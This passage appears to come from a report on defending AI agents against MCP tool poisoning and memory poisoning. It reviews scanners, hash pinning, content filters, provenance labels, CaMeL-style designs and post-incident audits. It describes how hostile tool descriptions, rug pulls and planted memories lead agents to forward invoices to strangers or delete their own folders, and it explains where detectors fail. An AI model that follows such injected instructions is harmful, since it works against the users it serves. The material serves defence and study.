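Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a program that helps users check tool descriptions. MCP-Scan finds the host applications' configuration files, connects to the servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. It checks these on the user's computer and also sends them to Invariant Labs, whose models scan them for malicious instructions.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists three kinds of tool poisoning that the scanner reports: a prompt injection in the tool's description, a reference to a tool on another server, and instructions that interfere with what the agent is doing. The second check targets shadowing. It can work without judging whether the text sounds hostile because a tool that adds numbers, for example, has no obvious reason to mention an email tool.

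The security company Snyk now maintains the scanner under the name Agent Scan, which also checks skills. To read the descriptions from a server on the user's computer, the scanner has to start that server, which runs its code. The scanner therefore asks for consent before starting each server, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers in an isolated environment. A scan can expose a hostile description before the model reads it, but it doesn't protect the computer from hostile code in the server.

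### How well scanners detect poisoned tools

Invariant Labs gave no detection rate when it launched MCP-Scan, and results for other scanners vary widely. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that its scanner detected 367 of 491 poisoned samples from MCPTox, or 74.7%. But the scanner looks partly for capabilities, such as writing files, that many legitimate tools also have. Without a test on legitimate tools, the 74.7% doesn't show how well the scanner distinguishes poisoned tools from legitimate ones.

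*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner detected 15.9% of the tampered cases and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, so a warning was no more likely for a tampered server than for a harmless one. The test used only the scanner's offline rules, which match known text patterns, and left out its optional language-model analysis. The rules missed reworded instructions and changes to a server's code that left its description unchanged.

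A language model can recognise reworded instructions, but it may also mistake a powerful tool for a hostile one. For example, a tool for deleting files sounds dangerous even when it does what the user wants. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's model-based check wrongly labelled some tools unsafe because it judged them by their descriptions instead of their code.

Kraishan's own scanner found no poisoned descriptions in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates that, at 95% confidence, the true share of servers with openly hostile descriptions is below 0.027%. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. The same calculation using only those 4,238 gives about 0.09%. The scanner also used only four patterns for tool poisoning, and Kraishan couldn't measure their accuracy because there were no detections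 to check by hand. The result is still useful evidence that crude tool poisoning was rare in the registry in August 2026.

### A pinning example

Pinning avoids the problem of recognising hostile text. When the user approves a tool, the host application calculates a hash of its description. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and even a one-letter change to the text produces a different string. The host application stores the hash and repeats the calculation whenever it fetches the description again:

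if *H*(current description) ≠ *H*(approved description), stop and ask the user

Suppose the owner of the small firm connects a tool that checks suppliers' bank details. The owner approves its one-sentence description, and the host application stores the hash. Several things could then happen:

| Event | Does the hash change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The server adds a hostile instruction to the description | Yes | The host application asks for approval again |
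| The server corrects a spelling mistake | Yes | The same request, though the change is harmless |
| The description was already hostile when the owner approved it | No | No warning |
| The tool returns a supplier's document that contains hostile text | No | No warning |
| The server's code starts copying data to a stranger | No | No warning |

Pinning therefore detects rug pulls that change a description, no matter how cleverly the attacker words the new text. In the first two cases, the owner sees the same kind of warning and has to work out which change matters. A host application can help by showing the old and new descriptions side by side.

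The last case resembles the copy of Postmark's server, whose new version only added a line of code. Pinning the server's package, which Invariant Labs also recommended, would have kept existing users on the previous, harmless version until they chose to update. Pinning wouldn't help with a server that runs on its supplier's computers, because the supplier can change the code without sending the user anything new.

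Frequent harmless changes could also teach users to approve every request. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its description or destination changed. Half of the servers that changed at all did so for the first time within a day. Most of the silent changes were new wording in the registry's short summary of the server, which is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The figures suggest that servers change often, but they do not measure how many warnings pinning would cause.

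A rarer but more worrying change affected 370 servers (4.2%), which kept their name but moved their connection address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that host applications also pin the address, and that the registry treat a new address as a change requiring the user's consent.

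### What MCP and its registry require

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and doesn't require pinning. It has no requirement to sign a tool's description, store its hash or ask the user to approve a new version. It recommends that host applications show users the inputs of a tool call before sending the call. It also recommends checking tool results before the model receives them, but doesn't specify what to check for.

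Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the July version, none of which concerns signed descriptions, hashes or renewed approval. Servers must now state how long a host application may treat a list of tools as fresh, which affects how quickly a new description arrives. This reduces repeated requests, but the user may not have approved a list that counts as fresh.

Developers have proposed stronger rules. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for software that manages MCP servers, describes SEP-1766, a proposal that would make servers publish a hash for every tool. SEP-1766 was still open on 1 May 2026. A separate draft hosted by the IETF, which develops internet standards, includes signed tool definitions, pinning and rug-pull detection.

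A published hash helps only if the host application has stored the old one, since a server that changes its description can publish a new hash with it. A signature adds evidence that a particular developer wrote the description and that nobody else has altered it, but a hostile developer could still sign a hostile description.

The official registry mainly verifies who published a server. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. The registry, which is still in preview, leaves security scanning to package libraries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. During planning, a registry maintainer told Socket, a software security company, that countermeasures against tool poisoning would have to wait until after the first version.

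Every entry in the Model Context Protocol registry must have a unique version string, and publishers can't change an entry once it is public. These rules pin only the entry's information about the server, such as its summary and where to find it. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A server can therefore change every tool description without publishing a new version.

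The MCP Registry requires a hash only for MCPB packages, which are downloadable bundles. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, the registry doesn't check the hash, but host applications do before installation. Their check confirms that the user has received the file the publisher listed. For packages from npm and three other sources, the registry checks that the package names the matching server, which is evidence of who owns the package but doesn't show that it is safe.

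*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from Model Context Protocol, advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware but deliberately keep servers with security vulnerabilities. They expect marketplaces to be stricter.

With no common rule, the developers of each host application decide whether a changed description needs new approval. Microsoft noted in a June 2026 warning that some configurations don't require it. An organisation that wants pinning has to check that its host application provides it, or add it separately.

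### Four filters against memory poisoning

The stranger's email about forwarding invoices reaches the agent as a tool result, so neither pinning nor scanning tool descriptions covers it. Developers can instead run a content filter, which examines incoming text and flags suspected prompt injections. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters as supplied on MPBench's attacks, then retrained three of them or adapted them to memory poisoning and tested those three again.

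The table separates attacks with explicit markers from those that look like ordinary information.

| Filter | All attacks caught | False alarms | Caught: explicit markers | Caught: ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
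| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor had the best balance and is by far the largest. Its language model has 70 billion parameters, while PIGuard's has 86 million. PromptArmor still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as hostile text.

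Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and not due to training. The adapted version of PromptArmor supports this, because it caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. The other two results are more mixed. Retraining cut CommandSans's false-alarm rate from 45.00% to 8.67%, and PIGuard caught over twice as many ordinary-looking attacks as before. But PIGuard's false alarms rose sixteenfold, and it may have partly learned the style of the benchmark, which a language model wrote from templates.

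The rates are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. MPBench has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples, but the filters' percentages are consistent with a test on about 300 of each. PromptArmor's percentages would correspond to 203 attacks caught and three false alarms. With three false alarms in 300, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.9%.

### How many alarms would be real

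A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most of the text an agent reads is harmless. Nobody knows what share is hostile. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and PromptArmor examines 100,000 items:

- 100 items are attacks. The filter catches about 68 and misses 32.
- 99,900 items are harmless. The filter flags 1% of them, or 999.

Of the 1,067 alarms, 68 are real, or about 6%. In general, if *π* is the share of items that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-alarm rate,

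*P*(attack, given an alarm) = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With the same filter, about 41% of alarms would be real if 1 item in 100 were hostile, but only 0.7% if 1 in 10,000 were. This share also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is uncertain. If 1 item in 1,000 were hostile, about 18% of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, but only 2% at a rate of 2.9%.

At an attack rate of 1 in 1,000, about 10% of PIGuard's alarms would be real, a higher share than PromptArmor's, because PIGuard raises a third as many false alarms. But PIGuard would miss 62 of the 100 attacks, while PromptArmor would miss 32. The share of a filter's alarms that are real is therefore a poor measure of protection by itself.

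Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the small firm's agent reads 200 items a day, the owner would see about two false alarms a day and a real one about once a week. An owner might tolerate that for a while, then start to dismiss the warnings. If the host application just doesn't save flagged text to memory, nobody has to review anything, though the agent will occasionally fail to keep a useful note. Automatically deleting flagged emails would be much harder to justify.

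### Filters as one layer among several

Defenders generally present filters as one part of a larger system. Invariant Labs argued from the start that security has to cover the data passing to and from the model as well as tool descriptions. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* calls for pinned versions, audit records and runtime controls on data flow. Dash and colleagues recommend stricter rules on what an agent may save, checks on saved entries, and provenance records. Microsoft lists prompt filtering, separation of instructions from outside content, user control over memories and continuous monitoring among its protections, but it gives no figures for how much each contributes.

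This reply has some merit, since a layer that misses a third of attacks still stops the rest. In AgentDojo, a separate detector stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the Downloads-folder incident, security software stopped the installation after the model had followed the hostile file's instructions.

MPBench tested the filters and the agents separately, so it didn't measure how many attacks would get past both. A rough estimate is possible if we assume the filter is equally likely to catch attacks that would have succeeded and attacks that would have failed. On HERMES without a filter, attacks with explicit markers were saved and later acted on in about 56% of attempts, and ordinary-looking ones in about 30%. With PromptArmor, these shares would fall to about 9% and 17%, making ordinary-looking attacks the more successful kind. OpenClaw's stricter saving policy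 limited this kind of attack, so a careful saving policy and a filter could complement each other.

A second filter may help much less than its detection rate suggests. If it misses the same plausible statements as the first, it adds little except more false alarms. Tools that examine different evidence are more promising, but they have problems too. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also tested a set of rules that monitors what programs ask the operating system to do, and it raised too many alarms, the opposite of the problem with Cisco's scanner.

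Existing tools also cover a limited range of threats. *MCP-38* (2026) divides threats to MCP systems into 38 categories and compares five security tools. MCP-Scan covers four categories, and all five tools together cover ten, partly because their coverage overlaps. The categories differ in importance, so these counts don't measure how much risk remains, but an organisation could install all five and still have large gaps.

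### What Microsoft's hunting queries can find

Security teams can also search for attacks that have already arrived. Microsoft published three queries for customers of its security products alongside its February 2026 study of "Summarize with AI" links. The first two search emails and Teams messages for links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". The third searches records of clicks on such links and works only for customers who use Microsoft's Safe Links.

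A match in an email or message shows that a suspicious link reached someone in the organisation. A match in the click records is more useful, because it identifies who opened the link and when. Microsoft says only that matching links indicate that users "may have clicked" and that their assistants' memories could be compromised.

The queries can't show whether the assistant saved anything or whether a saved memory changed an answer, because they don't search the assistant's memory or conversation records. A security team would have to ask the user to check the assistant's settings for an entry they don't remember creating. The queries make this manageable by narrowing the search to a few people.

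Some matches will be harmless. An employee might send a colleague a link that asks an assistant to summarise a report and cite its sources, and "cite" is one of the words the queries search for. Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate. The base-rate problem applies here too, although links with prefilled prompts are much rarer than ordinary emails.

Finding no matches is weak evidence that nobody's assistant has been poisoned. Like Microsoft's own study, the queries can miss a button on a website that an employee visited directly. Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to web traffic logs and browser histories, which could fill part of this gap. The queries also can't detect instructions hidden in a document or web page that the assistant reads, because these attacks don't use a prefilled link.

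The sample queries cover one week, and Microsoft's tool can search up to 30 days of raw data, but a planted memory has no such limit. If an employee clicked a link in March and the security team searches in June, the search won't find the click, even though the assistant may still be recommending the company.

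## Tracking where information came from and auditing afterwards

A content filter checks what a text says, so it has little to detect in a plausible false statement. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis screens every new memory. The screening caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections, but in another test it accepted all 360 false statements. These statements looked like ordinary conversation and got details wrong, such as how many playlists the user had. The filter could have rejected them only if it already had the correct details.

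Torres and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections in their attack messages. It caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Other defences record where text came from. A host application can record that it fetched a sentence from a stranger's email, even if nothing in the sentence looks suspicious. This record, called provenance, doesn't establish whether the sentence is true, since any source, including the agent's owner, can be right or wrong. But the application can use it to decide what the agent may do with the sentence before someone checks it.

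### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s, turns provenance into enforceable rules. The system labels each piece of data by its origin. Whenever a step combines several pieces, the result inherits their labels. Before an action with consequences, the system checks the labels of everything the action uses and refuses the action if the rules don't allow it. With two levels, trusted (1) and untrusted (0), a result *y* computed from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ* gets the lowest level among them:

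*trust*(*y*) = min(*trust*(*x₁*), …, *trust*(*xₙ*))

Suppose the small firm's host application has a rule that the agent may send invoices only to addresses with a trusted label.

| What the agent is about to do | Source of the address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send an invoice to the client | The owner's address book | The host application sends it |
| Send a copy to the stranger | The stranger's email | It stops and asks the owner |
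| Send a copy to the stranger a month later, because of a note in memory | The stranger's email, if the note has kept its label | It stops and asks the owner |
| Send an invoice to the client's new address | A genuine email from the client | It stops and asks the owner |

Ordinary program code makes these checks, so persuasive wording can't change the outcome. A system can also label data by who may see it. If the invoice's label allowed only the client to receive it, the host application would block the copy even if the stranger's address were in the address book.

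The last row shows the main drawback. A genuine change of address and a false one arrive through the same channel and get the same label, so the owner has to deal with both.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, was an early application of information-flow control to agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains that CaMeL combines such labels with an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023, using two models so that the one that plans never reads untrusted text. A task runs as follows:

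1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a detail from an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which extracts the detail but has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter stores the detail with a label and checks that label before using the detail in a tool call.

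A hostile email that deceives the second model can't add a step to the plan, but it can change a value that the plan will use, such as the address for an invoice. CaMeL therefore needs the labels as well as the separation between the two models.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without the label checks. Without the checks, injections in one attack category succeeded in 138 of 141 trials with the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer of the users' tasks. Another system in the comparison, RANDORI, had near-perfect security without this drop in completed tasks, so the drop may be due more to CaMeL's design than to information-flow control in general.

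Some failures occur in several such systems. For example, if the owner asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the agent is supposed to take the account number from that email, and a false number fits the request as well as a real one. The CaMeL paper treats a case like this as outside the attacks the system is meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems had trouble with the same few cases, and concludes that these cases show a limit of information-flow defences.

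*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, describes weaknesses in how the labels spread. A value can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition influenced it, and CaMeL can leak information when it retries after a refusal. The multi-agent version guarantees that agents stay within an approved plan, but untrusted data can also affect which branch of the plan runs, so a stranger may still influence which permitted outcome the user gets.

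### Gates on saving and retrieving memories

An agent with memory needs source labels that last beyond one task. A provenance gate uses these labels to control whether the agent may save, retrieve or act on an entry.

Torres and colleagues built such gates into a defence called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate memory for its origin *o* (1.0 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email) and its type *t* (1.0 for an instruction, 0 for a fact). The program then calculates a vulnerability score:

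*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

AM-Sentry rejects a memory if *V* is 0.6 or more, or if the memory doesn't seem useful enough. An instruction from an untrusted email has a *V* of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it, while the same instruction from the user has a *V* of zero.

This setting still admitted many attacks, such as 70% to 84% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks for signs that the first model was deceived. It admitted an average of 15% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B.

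AM-Sentry can also screen memories after retrieval. With this screen and the strictest setting, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three larger models and 20% on Llama, compared with an average of about 60% without a defence. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. With the A-MEM memory system, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, although Llama blocked many legitimate memories.

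These results are promising, but AM-Sentry relies on a language model to judge the source, so an attack that misleads the model can also cause it to misapply the gate. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

Aegis uses provenance differently. It saves the memory and lowers its rank in searches if it came from an untrusted source. The two parts of the ranking that matter here are

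*score* = *wₛ* × *similarity* + *wₜ* × *trust*

where similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × *wₜ* / *wₛ*.

With the product's default weights, this margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the defence had almost no effect. With the defence on, the agent answered 31.7% of questions correctly, compared with 30.0% with it off and 85.0% before the attack. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored memories.

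Karunanidhi then changed the weights, which raised the margin to 0.544, and ran three tests with 120 questions each:

| What the memory held | Correct answers, ranking by source off | Correct answers, higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False statements were the only untrusted entries | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False statements and many harmless untrusted entries | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the evidence came from untrusted sources | 85.8% | 4.2% |

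The 70.0% makes the defence look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted entries never contained an answer, and removing them also removed distractions. In the last test, the search returned the evidence for none of the questions. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but makes the memory useless.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well in this formula, and suggests reserving a limited number of places in the search results for untrusted entries. Nobody has tested that design in Aegis. The same problem appears in a study by Cerruti and others, cited by Motwani, in which filtering memories by source reduced unauthorised actions but also reduced legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

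### Ask, Forget, Repair

In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (November 2026), Motwani also tested a defence that let agents save and retrieve untrusted memories but limited the actions those memories could cause. The agents did simulated office work involving payments, billing contacts and reports for 20 invented companies. In each run, the user stated 20 details directly. Another 15 genuine details came only from outside documents, such as a supplier's email giving its bank account number. Hostile documents supplied 30 false items.

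Motwani compared three conditions. In the first, memories had no source labels. In the second, the host application labelled the user's statements as trusted. It labelled anything the model wrote as untrusted if the model had already read an outside document in that session. The model could see these labels but could ignore them.

In the third condition, the host application enforced the labels. An untrusted memory couldn't start an action. If the user's request depended on an untrusted detail, the application showed the user the detail and its source and asked for confirmation. A confirmed detail counted as the user's own statement. The simulated user approved all correct details and one in ten false ones.

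| Model | Attacks succeeded: no labels | Attacks succeeded: labels shown | Attacks succeeded: labels enforced | Requests completed unaided: no labels | Requests completed unaided: labels shown | Requests completed unaided: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
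| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns come from separate runs without hostile documents and count only requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

Showing the labels was enough for some models but not others. When a request to act could rely only on untrusted memories, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku declined to use them in all 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. When models could choose between a trusted and an untrusted entry, all six used the trusted one every time. Enforcing the labels avoids relying on the model's behaviour, which an organisation can't easily predict when no trusted entry is available and which an update could change.

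A test at Arcade.dev, a company that makes tools for agents, also suggests that warnings reduce contamination but don't prevent it. According to Argha's talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, one kind of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3% when the stored text carried a notice that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, called this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". The talk's summary doesn't name the model, the number of tests or the kind of contamination, so the result is weak evidence about other systems.

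Enforcement is also vulnerable because it relies on the user. All of the successful attacks on Llama went through confirmations that the simulated user approved. If that user approved half of the false details, attacks would succeed 15% of the time on Llama and 4% on Terra. They would still fail every time on Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, which never attempted an action based on an untrusted detail and so never triggered a confirmation.

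The identical 86% in the last column follows from the design of the test. Each of the 15 genuine outside details required one exchange with the user, the first time the agent needed it, and the runs without attacks had 105 requests:

15 / 105 ≈ 14%

The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent uses rather than how many requests it handles. If 1,000 requests relied on the same 15 facts, only 1.5% of them would require an exchange. A firm that deals with new suppliers every week would need more exchanges than one that has had the same clients for years.

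Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user for the detail in 9% to 13% of requests. Llama seldom asked, so the host application had to request about ten confirmations per 100 tasks. Confirming a detail is easier than looking it up, and if confirmed requests count as completed, Llama completed 96% of requests.

The simulated user also knew every correct answer, whereas a real owner might search the mailbox for a supplier's account number and copy it from the same false email. The hostile texts were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence, so Motwani treats the attack rates for undefended agents and for labels alone as lower bounds.

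Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, which limits how long a false memory can remain stored but also deletes genuine information. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama lacked a needed detail in 1% to 4% of requests with enforcement, compared with none without a defence.

The labels made repair much easier. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a false item. This removed all the false items a model had saved when the agent used labels, but left 67% to 93% of them in memory when it didn't, because the agent's notes didn't record their source. Motwani didn't count the genuine memories deleted along with the false ones. A label covers everything the agent notes after reading outside documents in a session, so withdrawing one bad email could also remove a correct detail from another.

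### Keeping the source when memories merge

Enforcing the labels reduced the share of requests that the careful models completed unaided, but showing the labels without enforcing them reduced it further. Sonnet completed 86% with labels enforced and 75% with labels only shown. This was mainly because the memory system regularly merged entries on the same topic and gave each merged entry the lowest trust level of its parts. After the user confirmed a supplier's account, the system merged that answer with an untrusted note and labelled the result untrusted, so the model asked again. Of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user, 55 concerned a detail the user had already supplied.

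Enforcement solved this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, another study that Motwani cites, each merged memory took the most restrictive label of its sources. Task success fell to about 5% because these labels spread so widely that the system treated almost everything as untrusted.

Summaries can also lose the label entirely, as they did in Dabirsiaghi's tests of coding agents, unless the host application copies the sources across. According to a teaching slide from UT Austin, source links, qualifications and open questions disappear first when a model summarises a summary. The slide recommends that agents pass on the location of the original file so that the next model can read it. This keeps the evidence available but also exposes the next model to any hostile text in the file.

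A stronger solution is to permanently record where information came from when the agent first saves it, and to carry that record into every summary. Motwani describes a system called TMA-NM that does this, and its creator, Louck, reports no successful attacks on eight models. The user must confirm uncorroborated outside content once before the agent can act on it. Karunanidhi adds that Louck has a computer-checked proof that defences based only on content or on an entry's history can fail if an attacker makes outside information appear to come from a trusted source.

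MemLineage estimates how much each source contributed to a derived entry, so that one minor untrusted source need not block a harmless action. However, if it underestimates an untrusted source's contribution, a false detail could get through.

### What the defences cost without an attack

A defence runs all the time, so its drawbacks in ordinary use can matter as much as the attacks it stops. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary conversations and 255 questions about them. One searched for typical injection phrases, one rejected text that didn't come from the user, one asked a model whether each message looked suspicious, and one asked a model to judge every retrieved memory.

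| Defence | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for injection phrases | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0% | 0% |
| Model judges each message | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Model judges each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The conversations had no information about their origin, so the system treated everything as coming from the user and the provenance check had nothing to reject. The zeros for this check therefore don't show that checking provenance has no downsides.

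No defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Accuracy also did not fully reflect the mistakes of the defence that judged retrieved memories, which withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, a reviewer and Bhowmik found a good reason for withholding only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them made a correct answer wrong in only three cases. The model judging the memories saw neither the question nor the original message, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

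An earlier version of the study reported that this defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from the mistake of running the defended and undefended agents on different models.

### Tracing a harmful action backwards

When a gate fails, someone may need to find out what happened. The usual logs don't connect the stranger's email to the forwarded invoices. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes recording these connections in a single graph called Agent-BOM, which has two layers. One contains what the agent has available, such as its model, tools and long-term memory. The other contains what happens during a task, including the inputs, goal, context, decisions and actions. Links show, for example, that a decision used a certain memory or that an action wrote a new one.

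An auditor starts from something suspicious and follows the links back to its source and forward to its effects. For the small firm, the path back from the harmful tool call would be:

copy sent to the stranger → call to the mail tool → decision → retrieved note → memory entry → decision to save → stranger's email

Each rule also sets the conditions for reporting an attack. A rule for memory poisoning might require both that a memory entry came from an untrusted source and that a later action used it, since an untrusted entry that the agent never used did no harm.

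Li and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw with GPT-5, using four staged attacks. In one, a planted memory later caused the agent to delete its own working folder. The audit started at the deletion, found the same command in long-term memory and traced it to an outside input that the agent had stored as a user preference. The researchers report reconstructing the whole chain in all four cases.

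Four successful examples don't establish how accurate the method is or how often it would blame a harmless memory. Li and colleagues staged the attacks and wrote the rules themselves. The deletion case was also relatively easy because the same command appeared in both the memory and the tool call. The link is less obvious when an agent rewords a false preference before acting on it.

The graph is missing anything the records don't capture. OpenClaw's ordinary logs weren't enough, so the researchers added code to record the full prompts, how OpenClaw assembled the context window, and how the model's outputs affected later steps. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the records.

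### MemAudit

A link in the graph doesn't prove that a memory caused an action. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, also from May 2026, test the cause by removing one memory and running the task again, much as Ahad and colleagues did with documents. For each retrieved memory *m*, they calculate

*influence*(*m*) = *harm*(original run) − *harm*(run without *m*)

Harm is 1 if the harmful outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the firm's agent stops forwarding invoices when the false note is gone, the note's influence is 1 − 0 = 1.

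Suppose the agent has also saved a record of an earlier forwarded invoice, and either entry alone is enough to make it forward the next one. Removing one entry then changes nothing, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. The test identifies neither entry as a cause, although together they caused the harm.

MemAudit therefore also searches for structural anomalies, which are memories that contradict others on similar subjects. It weights the causal test at 60% and the anomaly search at 40%, ranks the memories by the combined score, and deletes the most suspicious.

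Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, the attack in which ordinary users poison an agent's memory through their questions. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory in the question-answering test and 15% in the shopping test. The table gives attack success rates before and after the audit.

| Test and model | Before | Causal test only | Anomaly search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
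| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random had almost no effect, so MemAudit was finding the right entries. Another table in the paper gives 0% instead of 10% for DeepSeek on questions under the same conditions.

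MemAudit may not work as well elsewhere. The zero success rates appear only with the 60/40 weighting. When the causal test had 40% of the weight, attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded on 34% of questions, and when it had 80%, they succeeded on 29%. Tan and colleagues compared the weightings on the same tasks they used for the main results, so the 60/40 weighting may suit those tasks in particular.

They also state that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's goal. But they measure harm by checking for the attack's altered answers or for a purchase of the attacker's chosen product. The firm would have to define harm itself, for instance as sending an invoice to an address that the owner never approved. This is easy once the owner has noticed the stranger's address, but much harder if an assistant has only started to favour one supplier.

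MemAudit also fails when too much of the memory is poisoned. With 25% of entries poisoned, attacks on the question-answering agents succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit. With 24% poisoned, attacks on the shopping agents succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. At these levels the poisoned entries support one another, so removing one changes little and none looks unusual. One email is unlikely to fill a quarter of a large memory, but HERMES's notes file typically holds only 8 to 15 entries, so three or four poisoned notes could be enough. When poisoning is this widespread, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory.

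An audit needs the complete memory, a record of the harmful event and a way to run the agent again. A list of the memories the agent retrieved also helps, although MemAudit can repeat the search if the log doesn't include one. The agent has to run once for each retrieved memory. For the small firm, those runs would have to use a dummy mail tool to avoid sending more invoices.

### Existing standards and the privacy of logs

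General standards already cover parts of such a record. Wang and colleagues cite PROV-DM, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium for describing where data came from and who or what changed it, and OpenTelemetry, which traces operations as they pass between programs.

Li and colleagues judge that tracing and monitoring tools give only partial answers to all six of their audit questions, such as where a risk entered and whether it persisted, because an auditor still has to combine evidence from several places. Wang and colleagues list a common format for agent traces as an open problem. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete chain from source to action, so buyers have little basis for comparing products advertised as providing full traceability.

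Fuller logs also reduce privacy. To rerun the session of 2 March, the firm would have to keep the text of every email the agent read that day. If the owner later deleted one from the mailbox, a copy would remain in the log. In their tests, Tan and colleagues sent the agent's replays to outside model providers, and a firm that did the same would send its clients' information to a provider again.

The host application could save only the email's identifier and a hash of its text. The owner could then find the source of the false note and check that the email hadn't changed, as long as it was still in the mailbox. If it was gone, nobody could read it or rerun the session. Wang and colleagues consider auditing that protects privacy to be another unsolved problem.
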